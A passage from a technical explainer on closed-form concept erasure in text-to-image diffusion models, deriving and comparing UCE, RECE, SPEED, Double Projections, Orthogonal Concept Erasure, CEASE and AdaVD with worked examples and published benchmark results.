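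The first sum measures how far each target still is from its anchor. The second is the preservation term, and the last part penalizes the overall size of the edit.

### Solving for the edit

This expression is quadratic in $\Delta$, so it has its minimum where the derivative is zero. Dropping a common factor of two, that condition is

$$\alpha\sum_t \big[\Delta c_t - W(a_t - c_t)\big]c_t^\top + \beta\sum_r \Delta c_r c_r^\top + \lambda\Delta = 0$$

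Moving everything that contains $\Delta$ to the left gives

$$\Delta M = \alpha\sum_t W(a_t - c_t)c_t^\top, \qquad M = \alpha\sum_t c_t c_t^\top + \beta\sum_r c_r c_r^\top + \lambda I$$

and multiplying both sides by the inverse of $M$ gives the answer:

$$\Delta = \alpha\sum_t W(a_t - c_t)c_t^\top M^{-1}$$

With a single target, no retained concepts and $\alpha = \lambda = 1$, this reduces to the formula used earlier to show how damage spreads from "cat" to "lynx". The retained concepts enter only through $M$. Each one makes $M$ larger along its own direction and $M^{-1}$ smaller, so the edit has less effect on inputs in that direction. $M$ is a 768 by 768 matrix however many concepts are listed, which is why erasing a hundred concepts takes hardly longer than erasing one.

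The identity matrix $I$ ensures that $M$ has an inverse. Each concept adds at most one new direction to $M$, so with fewer than 768 concepts some directions would be missing. Gandikota and colleagues supply them by adding 768 artificial retained embeddings, each with a one in a single position and zeros elsewhere. The products $c_r c_r^\top$ of these embeddings add up to $I$. Retaining the embeddings is the same as penalizing the squared size of $\Delta$, because multiplying $\Delta$ by each one gives a different column of $\Delta$.

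This penalty protects all directions equally, whether or not they correspond to real concepts. TIME, an earlier editing method by Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, had no other protection. Gandikota and colleagues warn that making the model draw more female doctors may also change how it draws teachers. UCE lets a user protect "teacher" specifically by adding it to an explicit list of concepts to preserve.

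The weights can greatly change the result. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) set $\alpha$ to 1 and both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ to 0.1 in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, whose method, RECE, builds on UCE. Because the preservation term is a sum over the retained concepts, ten of them carry as much weight as one target with these values, and a longer list protects more strongly even if $\beta$ stays the same.

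### A two-dimensional example

Suppose embeddings have two numbers instead of 768 and the layer has one output. The target is $(1, 0)$, and a neighbor on the retain list is $(0.8, 0.6)$, so their cosine similarity is 0.8. Erasure calls for an output change of −1 on the target and 0 on the neighbor. With all three weights at 1,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

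and the edit is $\Delta = (-1, 0)\,M^{-1} \approx (-0.405,\ 0.143)$. On the target, the output changes by −0.405, so the target moves 40% of the way to its anchor. On the neighbor it changes by $0.8 \times (-0.405) + 0.6 \times 0.143 \approx -0.24$.

The table repeats the calculation with other weights, keeping $\alpha$ at 1. The last column shows the shift in a concept at $(0, 1)$, which isn't on any list and has nothing in common with the target.

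| Preservation weight $\beta$ | Size penalty $\lambda$ | Target moves | Retained neighbor shifts | Unlisted concept shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1 | 29% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 87% | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 81% | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1.33 |

Adding the preservation term cuts the damage to the neighbor from 0.40 to 0.24 but reduces the removal by a fifth. Raising its weight to 10 lowers both further. Lowering the size penalty moves the target further and the neighbor less, but it shifts the unlisted concept more. With no size penalty, the unlisted concept shifts more than the target does. This happens because canceling the edit's effect on the neighbor requires an opposing change along the direction in which the neighbor differs from the target, and the unlisted concept lies in exactly that direction.

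### Can the preservation error be zero?

Li and colleagues argue that weighted least squares "inherently" leaves some error on the retained concepts, and they give a proof that this error has a lower bound above zero. The last row of the table is a counterexample to the general claim, because the target moves all the way and the retained neighbor doesn't shift at all.

The proof avoids this case by assuming that $\lambda$ is not zero. It also assumes that the retained embeddings don't span the whole space, and an exact edit is often possible when they don't. If the target and retained embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then some $\Delta$ gives each exactly the output it should have. A 768-dimensional space can contain up to 768 linearly independent embeddings, and erasing 100 celebrities while retaining 100 others uses only 200. With fewer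 embeddings than dimensions, $M$ has no ordinary inverse when $\lambda = 0$, but a pseudo-inverse still finds the smallest exact edit.

The proof omits a condition that the claim needs. If every target is orthogonal to every retained concept, the retained concepts don't move even when $\lambda$ is positive. The proof wrongly uses the smallest non-zero singular value of $(C_* - C_1)C_1^\top$, where $C_*$ stacks the anchors and $C_1$ the targets, as a bound for all inputs, but this matrix maps any input orthogonal to the targets to zero. Real embeddings are very unlikely to be exactly orthogonal, so this gap matters little in practice.

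Li and colleagues are therefore right about UCE as people run it, with a positive size penalty and targets that resemble what should be kept, but wrong that the error is built into weighted least squares. A bound above zero also gives little information about how large the error is. In the example, an edit with a size penalty of 0.01 moves the target 97% of the way and shifts the neighbor by only 0.02.

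But an exact edit must be larger when the neighbor is closer to the erased concept. For a neighbor with a similarity of 0.99, the second number in $\Delta$ would rise from 1.33 to about 7, and damage to anything unlisted in that direction would grow correspondingly. If the retain list spans all 768 dimensions, only $\Delta = 0$ leaves everything on it unchanged, so no erasure is possible without some error. These problems are separate from the limit that Wang and colleagues derive from overlap inside the denoising network.

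### Erasing up to 1,000 artists

Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and put the rest on the retain list. They generated images from COCO captions. FID compares these images with real photographs. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to compare each image with the one the original model makes from the same prompt and noise, and is zero if the two are identical.

| Artists erased | Artists retained | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
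|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 31.32 | – | 14.49 |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 0.05 | 14.37 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 15.56 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 0.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.48 |

Up to 100 erasures, the images still look realistic and mostly match their captions, but their LPIPS distance from the originals rises steadily. By 500, the model breaks down even on everyday captions. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. The experiment doesn't settle this, because each additional erasure also removes an artist from the retain list.

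A second experiment separates the two by erasing ten random artists and varying the number retained from none to 1,500. It also checked 100 other artists who were on neither list. Retaining more artists reduced the damage to these 100, and with 500 or more retained there was almost none. Retaining 500 was enough to protect other artists from ten erasures, but not enough to protect even ordinary captions from 500 erasures, so the number of targets must have been a large part of the problem.

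No retain list was needed when the concepts had little in common. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, including a church, a golf ball and a French horn, with only the 768 artificial embeddings for protection. Average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on the erased class and rose from 78.2% to 79.8% on the other nine. With ESD-u, accuracy was 12.6% on the erased class and 63.2% on the others. This result agrees with the formula, in which damage is proportional to similarity, but the experiment didn't test closely related concepts.

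The only published comparison with and without the preservation term that gives exact figures concerns bias. The aim was for images of 35 professions to be half male and half female. The average deviation from that ratio was 0.67 in the original model, 0.44 under TIME and 0.31 under TIME with the preservation term. The gain was uneven across professions, as the deviation fell from 0.34 to 0.07 for "teacher" but rose from 0.32 to 0.57 for "assistant".

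Gandikota and colleagues also found that UCE changed the styles of unerased artists less than ESD-x and Concept Ablation did. When erasing several artists, they limited both of those methods to 1,000 training steps in total because longer training harmed the models. The comparison reflects UCE's speed fairly but doesn't show the other two methods at their best.

### Why errors add up

In the formula, a retained concept moves by

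$$\Delta c_r = \alpha\sum_t W(a_t - c_t)\,\big(c_t^\top M^{-1} c_r\big)$$

so each target contributes its own displacement. If these pointed in unrelated directions, many would cancel. But people usually erase concepts of one kind and give them all the same anchor, such as "art" for painters or "person" for celebrities. The displacements then share a direction and accumulate.

A simplified case shows how fast. Let every artist's embedding have length one and let any two have a similarity of 0.5. Keep all weights at 1 and ask for the same output change on every target. If $n$ artists are erased and $m$ retained, the formula moves an artist on neither list by

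$$\frac{n}{n + m + 3}$$

of the change meant for the targets, and a retained artist by two-thirds of that. With ten erased and none retained, an outsider moves 77% of the way. Retaining 500 brings this down to 2%, in line with the second experiment above. With 100 erased and 100 retained, an outsider moves 49% of the way and even a retained artist moves 33%.

This happens because all the artists share one direction, and a linear map can respond to that direction in only one way. Erasing the targets moves the response toward "art" and preserving the retained artists moves it back, so the outcome depends largely on how many artists are in each group. After enough erasures, the edit amounts to a general rule that turns every artist into "art". Something similar probably explains why, when Li and colleagues used UCE to erase 100 celebrities, most of the others also became unrecognizable.

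The growth is visible within the first three targets. In Li and colleagues' tests of UCE, erasing Snoopy left Pikachu's FID at 19.06. Erasing Mickey as well raised it to 23.51, and also erasing SpongeBob raised it to 29.20.

### RECE: erasing what the first edit missed

UCE's weaker side is removal. It changes the response to one embedding per target, and other embeddings can still produce the old keys and values. Gong and colleagues find such an embedding with a second formula. They look for the $c'$ that makes the edited matrices respond as the original ones did to the target $c$:

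$$\min_{c'}\ \sum_i \lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c' - W_i^{\text{old}}c \rVert^2 + \mu\lVert c' \rVert^2$$

where $i$ runs over the key and value matrices. The solution is

$$c' = \Big(\mu I + \sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)c$$

When the target was "nudity", feeding this $c'$ to a model edited with UCE made it generate nude images again. RECE therefore treats $c'$ as a new target, erases it with UCE's formula, derives another embedding from the result and repeats. Gong and colleagues used three rounds for nudity and one for artistic styles. They stopped once the derived embeddings no longer produced nudity, because erasing harmless embeddings only damages the model. The process took 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE.

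RECE keeps UCE's preservation term in every round and adds the penalty $\mu\lVert c' \rVert^2$, which favors a shorter $c'$ and so a smaller edit. A $c'$ of zero would cause no edit. Without this penalty, the model drew unrelated concepts poorly. As $\mu$ rose, CLIP scores on COCO captions improved and the images stayed closer to the originals, while the amount of remaining nudity showed no steady trend.

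The extra rounds improved removal. A detector found 646 nude body parts in 4,703 images from the unedited model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. The Ring-A-Bell attack recovered nudity in 33.1% of cases after UCE and 13.4% after RECE. UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded in 65.5% of cases after RECE, down from 79.6% after UCE.

This had little effect on unrelated content, as FID against the original model's COCO images rose from 1.82 to 2.82. It affected similar concepts more. After Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh, Monet's FID was 40.49 under UCE and 61.09 under RECE, and Picasso's was 43.02 and 60.57. Part of that difference arose because UCE had removed little of Van Gogh's style. Its CLIP score for Van Gogh fell only from 28.75 to 28.10, while RECE's fell to 26.39.

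RECE still starts from the embedding of a word, so it depends on what the model associates with that word. Given the prompt "nudity", Stable Diffusion v1.4 drew almost only women. RECE cut detected female body parts from 204 to 8 but male ones only from 56 to 10, and Gong and colleagues attribute the difference to this bias in the word. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues more broadly that closed-form edits consistently fail on paraphrases that evoke a concept without naming it, because these edits define the target by a few short prompts that name it. The paper proposes instead to define the target by the activations the concept produces in cross-attention.

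## SPEED: edits confined to directions that leave retained concepts unchanged

UCE treats preservation as one term in a sum, so a retained concept that resembles the target usually shifts somewhat. SPEED, the method of Li and colleagues, instead requires preservation by restricting the edit to directions that leave the retained concepts unchanged. Like UCE, it computes the new weights by formula, in a few seconds.

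### Finding the allowed directions

Each row of a weight change $\Delta$ is a vector in the same 768-dimensional space as the text embeddings. A retained concept's output stays the same, $\Delta c_r = 0$, when every row is at right angles to $c_r$. The directions at right angles to all the retained embeddings make up the null space, and SPEED finds them in four steps:

1. Stack the retained embeddings as the columns of a matrix $C_0$.
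2. Take the singular value decomposition of $C_0C_0^\top$. This gives 768 perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how far the retained embeddings, taken together, extend along it.
3. Keep only the directions whose singular value is zero, as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$. No retained embedding has any component along these.
4. Form the projection $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$ and multiply the edit by it.

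The projected edit $\Delta P$ satisfies $\Delta P C_0 = 0$ whatever $\Delta$ was, so the preservation term drops out. With targets stacked in $C_1$ and anchors in $C_*$, what remains is

$$\min_\Delta\ \lVert (W + \Delta P)C_1 - WC_* \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2$$

Li and colleagues trace the idea to continual learning, the field from which Selective Amnesia took its weight penalty. In 2021, Shipeng Wang and colleagues trained networks on one task after another and projected each gradient onto the null space of the covariance of features from earlier tasks. This covariance corresponds to $C_0C_0^\top$, but is computed from a layer's past inputs instead of concept embeddings. AlphaEdit (Fang and colleagues, 2024), which shares an author, Houcheng Jiang, with SPEED, applied the constraint to language models to keep a change to one stored fact from altering others.

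### The two-dimensional example with no shift allowed

For a single target $c_t$ with anchor $a$, and a weight $\lambda$ on the size penalty, the solution is

$$\Delta P = \frac{W(a - c_t)\,(Pc_t)^\top}{\lambda + \lVert Pc_t\rVert^2}$$

where $Pc_t$ is the part of the target's embedding that lies outside the span of the retained ones. The target moves a fraction $\lVert Pc_t\rVert^2 / (\lambda + \lVert Pc_t\rVert^2)$ of the way to its anchor.

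In the earlier example, the target was $(1, 0)$ and the retained neighbor was $(0.8, 0.6)$. The only direction perpendicular to the neighbor is $(0.6, -0.8)$. The target has a component of 0.6 along it, so $\lVert Pc_t\rVert^2 = 0.36$. With a penalty of 1, the target moves $0.36/1.36$, or 26%, of the way. The edit is about $(-0.265,\ 0.353)$, and it changes the neighbor by $0.8 \times (-0.265) + 0.6 \times 0.353 = 0$.

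The table sets this beside UCE with a preservation weight of 1. The unlisted concept is again $(0, 1)$.

| Size penalty $\lambda$ | Method | Target moves | Retained neighbor shifts | Unlisted concept shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UCE | 40% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 1 | Null space | 26% | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | UCE | 81% | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | Null space | 78% | 0 | 1.04 |
| 0 | Either | 100% | 0 | 1.33 |

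UCE would produce the null-space edit if its preservation weight grew without limit. Li and colleagues write that SPEED brings the preservation error to zero "without compromising erasure efficacy". In the example, this claim is wrong at a penalty of 1, where fully protecting the neighbor reduces the removal by a third, and nearly right at 0.1.

How far the target moves depends on how large $\lVert Pc_t\rVert^2$ is compared with the penalty. At a penalty of 1, a target embedding ten times as long, at the same angle to the neighbor, would move 97% of the way. A target of length one whose neighbor had a similarity of 0.99 would move only 2%. So removal should be weakest when a retained concept lies very close to the target, which is also where protection is most needed.

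SPEED has had mixed results in erasing concepts. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, erased five everyday classes one at a time and had CLIP classify 200 images of each. After SPEED, CLIP still recognized an airplane in 57.78% of images and a bird in 38.48%, compared with 40.32% and 10.71% after UCE. SPEED did better on cats (0.36% against 2.35%) and deer (2.17% against 11.88%). Across all five classes, CLIP recognized the erased object in 21.82% of images after SPEED and 14.00% after UCE. These results show that SPEED can fail badly at removing an ordinary object, but they don't reliably isolate the effect of its constraint, because Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival method and SPEED differs from UCE in more than the projection.

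### A longer retain list leaves less room

The null space has $768 - \text{rank}(C_0)$ dimensions, where the rank counts the independent directions among the retained embeddings. A list of 100 celebrities leaves at least 668 dimensions free. But for cartoon characters, Li and colleagues used a list of 1,352 fictional characters from Wikipedia pages with enough views, and for painters they used a list of 1,734 artists. Lists that long can fill all 768 dimensions, in which case $P$ is zero and no edit is possible.

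The way out, which SPEED takes over from AlphaEdit, is to count small singular values as zero. That frees some directions, but the retained embeddings do extend a little way along them, so the edit now disturbs the concepts it was supposed to leave alone. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (not the team behind SELECT) put a bound on the disturbance:

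$$\lVert \Delta c_r \rVert \le \lVert \Delta \rVert\,\sigma$$

Here $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the most the edit can stretch a unit vector, and $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of $C_0$ left out of the approximation. Li and colleagues set their cutoff at 0.1 when erasing a few concepts and 0.0001 when erasing many. The cutoff applies to the singular values of $C_0C_0^\top$, which are the squares of those of $C_0$, so $\sigma$ can be as large as 0.32 for a few concepts and 0.01 for many.

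A short list therefore leaves most concepts without a guarantee, but lengthening it weakens the guarantee for every concept on it. SPEED's additions to the basic projection are meant to avoid this tradeoff.

### Choosing what the list should contain

**Filtering.** SPEED shortens the list of retained concepts by dropping those that erasure would hardly affect. It computes the edit without any preservation, $\Delta_{\text{erase}}$, and measures how far this would move each concept $c_0$ on the list. Li and colleagues call the squared distance, $\lVert \Delta_{\text{erase}}\,c_0 \rVert^2$, the prior shift. A concept stays on the list only if its prior shift is above the list's average.

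With one target, the prior shift is proportional to the square of the dot product $c_t \cdot c_0$, so SPEED keeps the concepts for which that square is above average. For example, if three retained concepts have embeddings of equal length and similarities to the target of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the squared similarities are 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Their average is 0.36, so SPEED keeps only the closest concept.

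This rule can miss concepts that SPEED's edit damages, because it predicts the damage from a different edit, one without protection. In the two-dimensional example, the concept at $(0, 1)$ has a prior shift of zero, so the filter would drop it. The null-space edit still shifts it by 0.35, because protecting the neighbor turns the edit's direction toward $(0, 1)$. The filter doesn't check whether a real concept lies in that direction, though this is less likely in 768 dimensions.

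**Directed augmentation.** The shortened list covers only a few points in the embedding space, so SPEED adds variations of each remaining concept. It creates them by adding noise only along the direction to which $W$ responds least, which keeps the layer's output for each variation close to its output for the original. Random noise in all directions tends to produce meaningless embeddings, and protecting those needlessly restricts the edit. SPEED makes ten variations per concept and filters them by the same rule.

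All the noise lies along a single direction, so any number of variations adds at most one dimension to the span. With an exact null space, one variation would have the same effect as ten. The number matters only because of the cutoff, since extra variations enlarge some singular values and can push them above it. Li and colleagues found that preservation improved from one variation to ten and worsened from ten to twenty.

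**Equality constraints.** Every image generation uses the start token, which CLIP's encoder places before each prompt, and the empty prompt, which classifier-free guidance uses at every step. The encoder processes text from left to right, so the start token's embedding is the same whatever follows. SPEED stacks the embeddings of both inputs in $C_2$ and adds the condition $\Delta P C_2 = 0$. The edit still has a closed-form solution, and it leaves the outputs for these inputs unchanged even if the null space for the retained concepts is approximate.

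### What each part contributed

Li and colleagues tested the parts of SPEED by erasing Van Gogh. The table gives the CLIP score for Van Gogh (28.75 before the edit), the average FID for Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio, and the FID on COCO captions. The row for UCE averages its published scores for the same four painters.

| Version | Van Gogh CLIP score | Other painters' FID | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|
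| Projection only | 27.20 | 50.43 | 26.33 |
| With equality constraints | 27.20 | 48.17 | 24.95 |
| With constraints and filtering | 26.68 | 38.02 | 20.57 |
| With random augmentation added | 26.30 | 32.62 | 20.99 |
| Full SPEED (directed augmentation) | 26.29 | 29.35 | 20.36 |
| UCE | 28.10 | 44.46 | 19.63 |

Filtering accounts for about half of the gain for the other painters, and it also improved removal. This is what one would expect if the list of retained concepts had been too long, since a shorter list gives the edit more directions to use.

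The top row is more surprising because projection alone damaged the other painters more than UCE did. It also removed more of Van Gogh, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but confining an edit to an approximate null space did not guarantee better preservation.

Another part of SPEED's advantage, unrelated to null spaces, comes from editing only the value matrices, whereas UCE edits both keys and values. When Li and colleagues let SPEED edit both, the other painters' average FID rose from 29.35 to 42.02, close to UCE's 44.46, while Van Gogh's CLIP score barely changed (26.24). This version of SPEED did about as much damage as UCE but removed far more of Van Gogh. For preservation, though, leaving the keys unedited mattered more than any single addition in the table.

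UCE did better than SPEED in some comparisons. With Picasso erased, Monet's FID was 19.87 under SPEED and 16.72 under UCE. With Monet erased, Picasso's FID was 41.21 under SPEED and 38.73 under UCE. In both cases, UCE had again removed less of the target. SPEED did consistently better with cartoon characters, where both methods lowered Snoopy's CLIP score to a similar level. Pikachu's FID was 16.81 after SPEED erased Snoopy and 21.40 after it erased Mickey and SpongeBob too. That rise was less than half as large as UCE's.

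### Erasing up to 100 celebrities

The difference is much larger with many targets. In the celebrity test described earlier, Li and colleagues erased 10, 50 or 100 people at once, using the same retain list of 100 others each time. Each cell gives the percentage of erased celebrities still recognized, then the same percentage for retained celebrities.

| Method | 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased |
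|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 91.99 / 89.66 | 93.08 / 89.66 | 90.18 / 89.66 |
| UCE | 0.20 / 71.19 | 0 / 31.94 | 0 / 20.92 |
| MACE | 1.62 / 87.73 | 3.41 / 84.31 | 4.80 / 80.20 |
| SPEED | 1.81 / 89.09 | 3.46 / 88.48 | 5.87 / 85.54 |

When 100 celebrities were erased, SPEED left five percentage points more of the retained celebrities recognizable than MACE did, but also one point more of the erased ones. SPEED took 5 seconds and MACE took 29 minutes, although Sun and colleagues point out that SPEED's time excludes preparing the retain set.

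This setting suits the method best. A hundred embeddings leave plenty of room in 768 dimensions, so there is little need to shorten the retain list. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* reports that the official settings for erasing many concepts skip the filter. The test is also favorable, because the 100 celebrities in the second figure are the retain list itself, so 85.54% measures how well SPEED protects people it was told to protect. Nobody checked celebrities who were on neither the retain list nor the erase list. On COCO captions, which the retain list doesn't cover, FID rose from 30.02 with 10 celebrities erased to 44.97 with 100, slightly better than MACE's 50.41.

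UCE's collapse also deserves some caution. When Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 erasures, UCE kept 76.79% of the retained celebrities recognizable, but also 58.67% of the erased ones. Different weights in UCE's formula would explain so large a difference, though neither team reports trying several. In the repeat, SPEED left 5.21% of the erased celebrities recognizable and kept 92.67% of the retained ones, while MACE left 8.02% and kept 91.60%. SPEED therefore still outperforms UCE, but its lead over MACE in preservation shrinks to about a point.

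### What an exact guarantee covers

In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the prompt reaches the denoising network only through cross-attention. If an edit left the keys and values unchanged for every token in a prompt and in the empty prompt, the model would generate exactly the same image from the same starting noise. A guarantee that a linear layer's outputs stay unchanged can therefore extend to whole images, but only if it holds for every token in the prompt.

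In practice, SPEED doesn't fully protect the concepts on its retain list. The list holds one embedding for "Monet", but the text encoder gives a word a different embedding depending on its position and the words before it. Zhang and colleagues give these two effects as the reasons their own method, which also keeps retained embeddings exactly fixed, still lowers accuracy on retained classes. A test prompt about rolling hills in Monet's style also includes tokens for hills and brushwork, which a list of painters doesn't protect. These gaps are probably why SPEED lost four points of accuracy on celebrities it had listed.

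An unlisted concept is guaranteed to stay unchanged only if its embedding is a weighted sum of the listed concepts' embeddings. Any part outside their span can change, and the example shows that it may change more than under UCE. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a linear projection may miss nonlinear interactions between concepts, so preservation could fail for closely entangled concepts or subtle styles.

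The guarantee doesn't ensure removal of the target either, since other phrases may still evoke it. When Li and colleagues erased nudity, their retain list held only the empty prompt, so the null space was almost the entire space and the edit was almost unconstrained. UnlearnDiffAtk still recovered nudity in 75% of cases after SPEED, compared with 80% after UCE. Adding RECE's repeated rounds of erasure lowered this to 45% and raised FID on COCO captions from 37.82 to 39.51.

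### Double Projections: an exact edit with no size penalty

Zhang and colleagues keep the null-space condition and drop the penalty on the size of the edit. Let the columns of $U_2$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the null space, and let $x = U_2^\top c_t$ be the target's coordinates in it. The smallest edit that sends the target all the way to its anchor is

$$\Delta = \frac{W(a - c_t)\,x^\top}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\,U_2^\top$$

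It exists whenever the target isn't a weighted sum of retained embeddings. In the two-dimensional example, it gives $(-1,\ 1.33)$, the same edit as UCE without a penalty.

That is hard to reconcile with the argument Zhang and colleagues make against UCE. They compare UCE to fitting a line through scattered points, where the best line misses most of them. But the previous section showed that when the embeddings are linearly independent, least squares without a size penalty fits every point exactly and gives the same answer as Double Projections. Much of the measured improvement may therefore come from dropping the penalty.

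The other projection in the name determines the anchor. The user may pick several safe concepts, and the method uses the point in their span closest to the target. This tends to make the edit smaller. When the target was "church", 12% of images were still recognizable as churches with "factory" alone, compared with 3% with "tower" and "factory" together. Most of the experiments use a single anchor concept.

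Zhang and colleagues erased ten ImageNet objects and five painters' styles, one at a time, and measured accuracy on the target and on the others in its group.

| Test | Target accuracy: unedited | UCE | Double Projections | Points lost on others: UCE | Double Projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 85.9% | 7.8% | 0.8% | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Styles, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 79.5% | 14.5% | 11.7% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
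| Objects, FLUX | 90.6% | 23.9% | 1.0% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

UCE's object scores are lower because it edits only the last token of a name. For "golf ball", it replaced "ball" but left "golf", and 56% of the images were still recognized as golf balls. When Zhang and colleagues had UCE edit every token for one of the two affected objects, the target's accuracy fell from 12% to 2%, as low as under their own method. Damage to other classes fell from 20.8 points to 16.2, still far above the 3.3 under Double Projections. Editing only the last token therefore explains much of the difference in removal but little of the difference in preservation.

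In FLUX, Zhang and colleagues edited the embedding layers, which process each word before its position and neighboring words are mixed in. They argue that this makes preservation exact. Images of non-target classes still changed, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.058 from the originals (0.118 under UCE). The images would have been identical if the edited layers had given the same output as before for every token. The outputs for some tokens must therefore have changed, perhaps for ordinary words that weren't on the list of retained concepts.

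*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* also tests seven other classes after erasing "cassette player" from FLUX, including an elephant, an airliner and a loudspeaker. Average accuracy fell by 0.43 points under Double Projections and 4.43 under UCE, and the loudspeaker, the class closest to the erased one, became slightly easier to recognize under both. The main paper presents the test as going beyond the retain set, but the appendix describes the loudspeaker as part of that set, so it is unclear how far the results apply to unlisted concepts.

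### Orthogonal Concept Erasure: rotating the weights

UCE, SPEED and Double Projections all add an update to $W$. Orthogonal Concept Erasure, by Sun and colleagues, instead multiplies $W$ by a rotation $Q$, a matrix with $Q^\top Q = I$. This gives up the exact guarantee but preserves the lengths of the columns of $W$ and the angles between them.

A small experiment on the word "cat" motivates the method. Halving the key and value weights hardly affected the cats, while slightly rotating the whole layer changed what the model drew. Rotating each column separately ruined the images. Sun and colleagues conclude that a concept's meaning depends on direction and that image quality depends on the angles between columns, though pictures of one concept are weak evidence for such a general claim.

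For a single target, they look for the rotation that minimizes

$$\lVert QWC_1 - WC_* \rVert^2 + \lVert QWC_0 - WC_0 \rVert^2$$

Finding the best rotation between two sets of vectors is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which a singular value decomposition solves directly. As in UCE, preservation is one term in a sum, so retained concepts can shift. When erasing many targets, Sun and colleagues replace the erasing term with one that acts on the whole subspace the targets span, because sending each target to its own anchor creates conflicting demands. With 100 celebrities erased, this change cut the share of them still recognized from 7.59% to 3.44% and raised the share of retained celebrities recognized from 91.37% to 94.42%.

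The retained set also includes an average over the token embeddings of 30,000 COCO captions. The preservation term only needs the sum of $cc^\top$, so this takes about three seconds and is done once. An exact null-space constraint on so many tokens would probably prevent any edit. Without the caption average, FID on COCO rose from 18.33 to 22.76, while accuracy on retained celebrities hardly changed (94.32%). The captions therefore protect everyday content but do little to protect celebrities. They also come from the same collection as the test captions, so the COCO scores partly measure how well SPEED protects content it was given to retain.

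On the five everyday classes, CLIP still recognized the target in 4.61% of images, compared with 21.82% after SPEED. Accuracy on the other classes was 98.68%, compared with 98.47% after SPEED and 98.69% for the unedited model, so the improvement over SPEED was almost entirely in removal. Sun and colleagues note that when a method works with subspaces, the replacement may fall between concepts and not match the chosen anchor.

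### CEASE: when requests arrive one at a time

SPEED erased 100 celebrities in a single joint edit. A company that receives removal requests over months would have to edit the same model repeatedly. Each edit leaves the retain list nearly unchanged but can disturb anything outside that list's span, and the disturbances add up. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues applied SPEED to 100 celebrities in sequence. FID on COCO captions reached 107.2, more than twice the 44.97 that Li and colleagues reported for the joint edit, and accuracy on retained celebrities fell from 70.6% to 54.4%. Wu and colleagues used the looser cutoff of 0.1 throughout, which may have made the damage worse.

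They trace the accumulation to the anchor, "person", which all the edits share, and to the similar directions in which many edits push the layer's output. Their method, CEASE, adds the anchor to SPEED's equality constraints so that later edits can't change it. When a new edit would interfere with earlier ones, CEASE also removes the part of it that points along their main output directions. With both changes, COCO FID stayed at 46.2 and retained accuracy at 65.9%, but 3.5% of the erased celebrities were still recognized, compared with 0.3% under SPEED. Most of the improvement in COCO FID came from the anchor constraint, which lowered it to 48.6 on its own.

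On Stable Diffusion v2.1, which has a different text encoder, CEASE fell much further behind SPEED in erasure, leaving 34.2% of the erased celebrities recognizable against 12.2%. Its COCO FID was only slightly better, at 38.2 against 41.9, and its accuracy on the retained celebrities was lower, at 69.6% against 72.0%.

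## AdaVD and CARE: subtracting the target's direction while the model runs

The methods described so far train or calculate new weights before the model is used. AdaVD (Adaptive Value Decomposer) leaves the weights unchanged and edits the value vectors each time the model generates an image. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces the method, which is designed to work without a retain set. Some of the team also worked on SPEED.

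### Subtracting the target from each value vector

For each prompt token's value vector $v$ in a cross-attention layer, AdaVD computes a matching vector $t$ for the target. For "Van Gogh", it takes the text embedding of the last token, "gogh", and multiplies it by the layer's value matrix. It uses this $t$ at every position except the start token, which it doesn't edit. It then subtracts the part of $v$ that lies along $t$:

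$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{t \cdot v}{t \cdot t}\,t$$

With $\delta = 1$, this is a projection that removes the part of $v$ along $t$ and leaves the part orthogonal to $t$ unchanged. With several targets, AdaVD computes the part of $v$ that lies in the span of their vectors, splits it among the targets, and scales each share separately.

The factor $\delta$ is a gate, which depends on the cosine similarity between the token and the target:

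$$\delta = \frac{s}{1 + e^{-p(\cos(t,v) - \epsilon)}}$$

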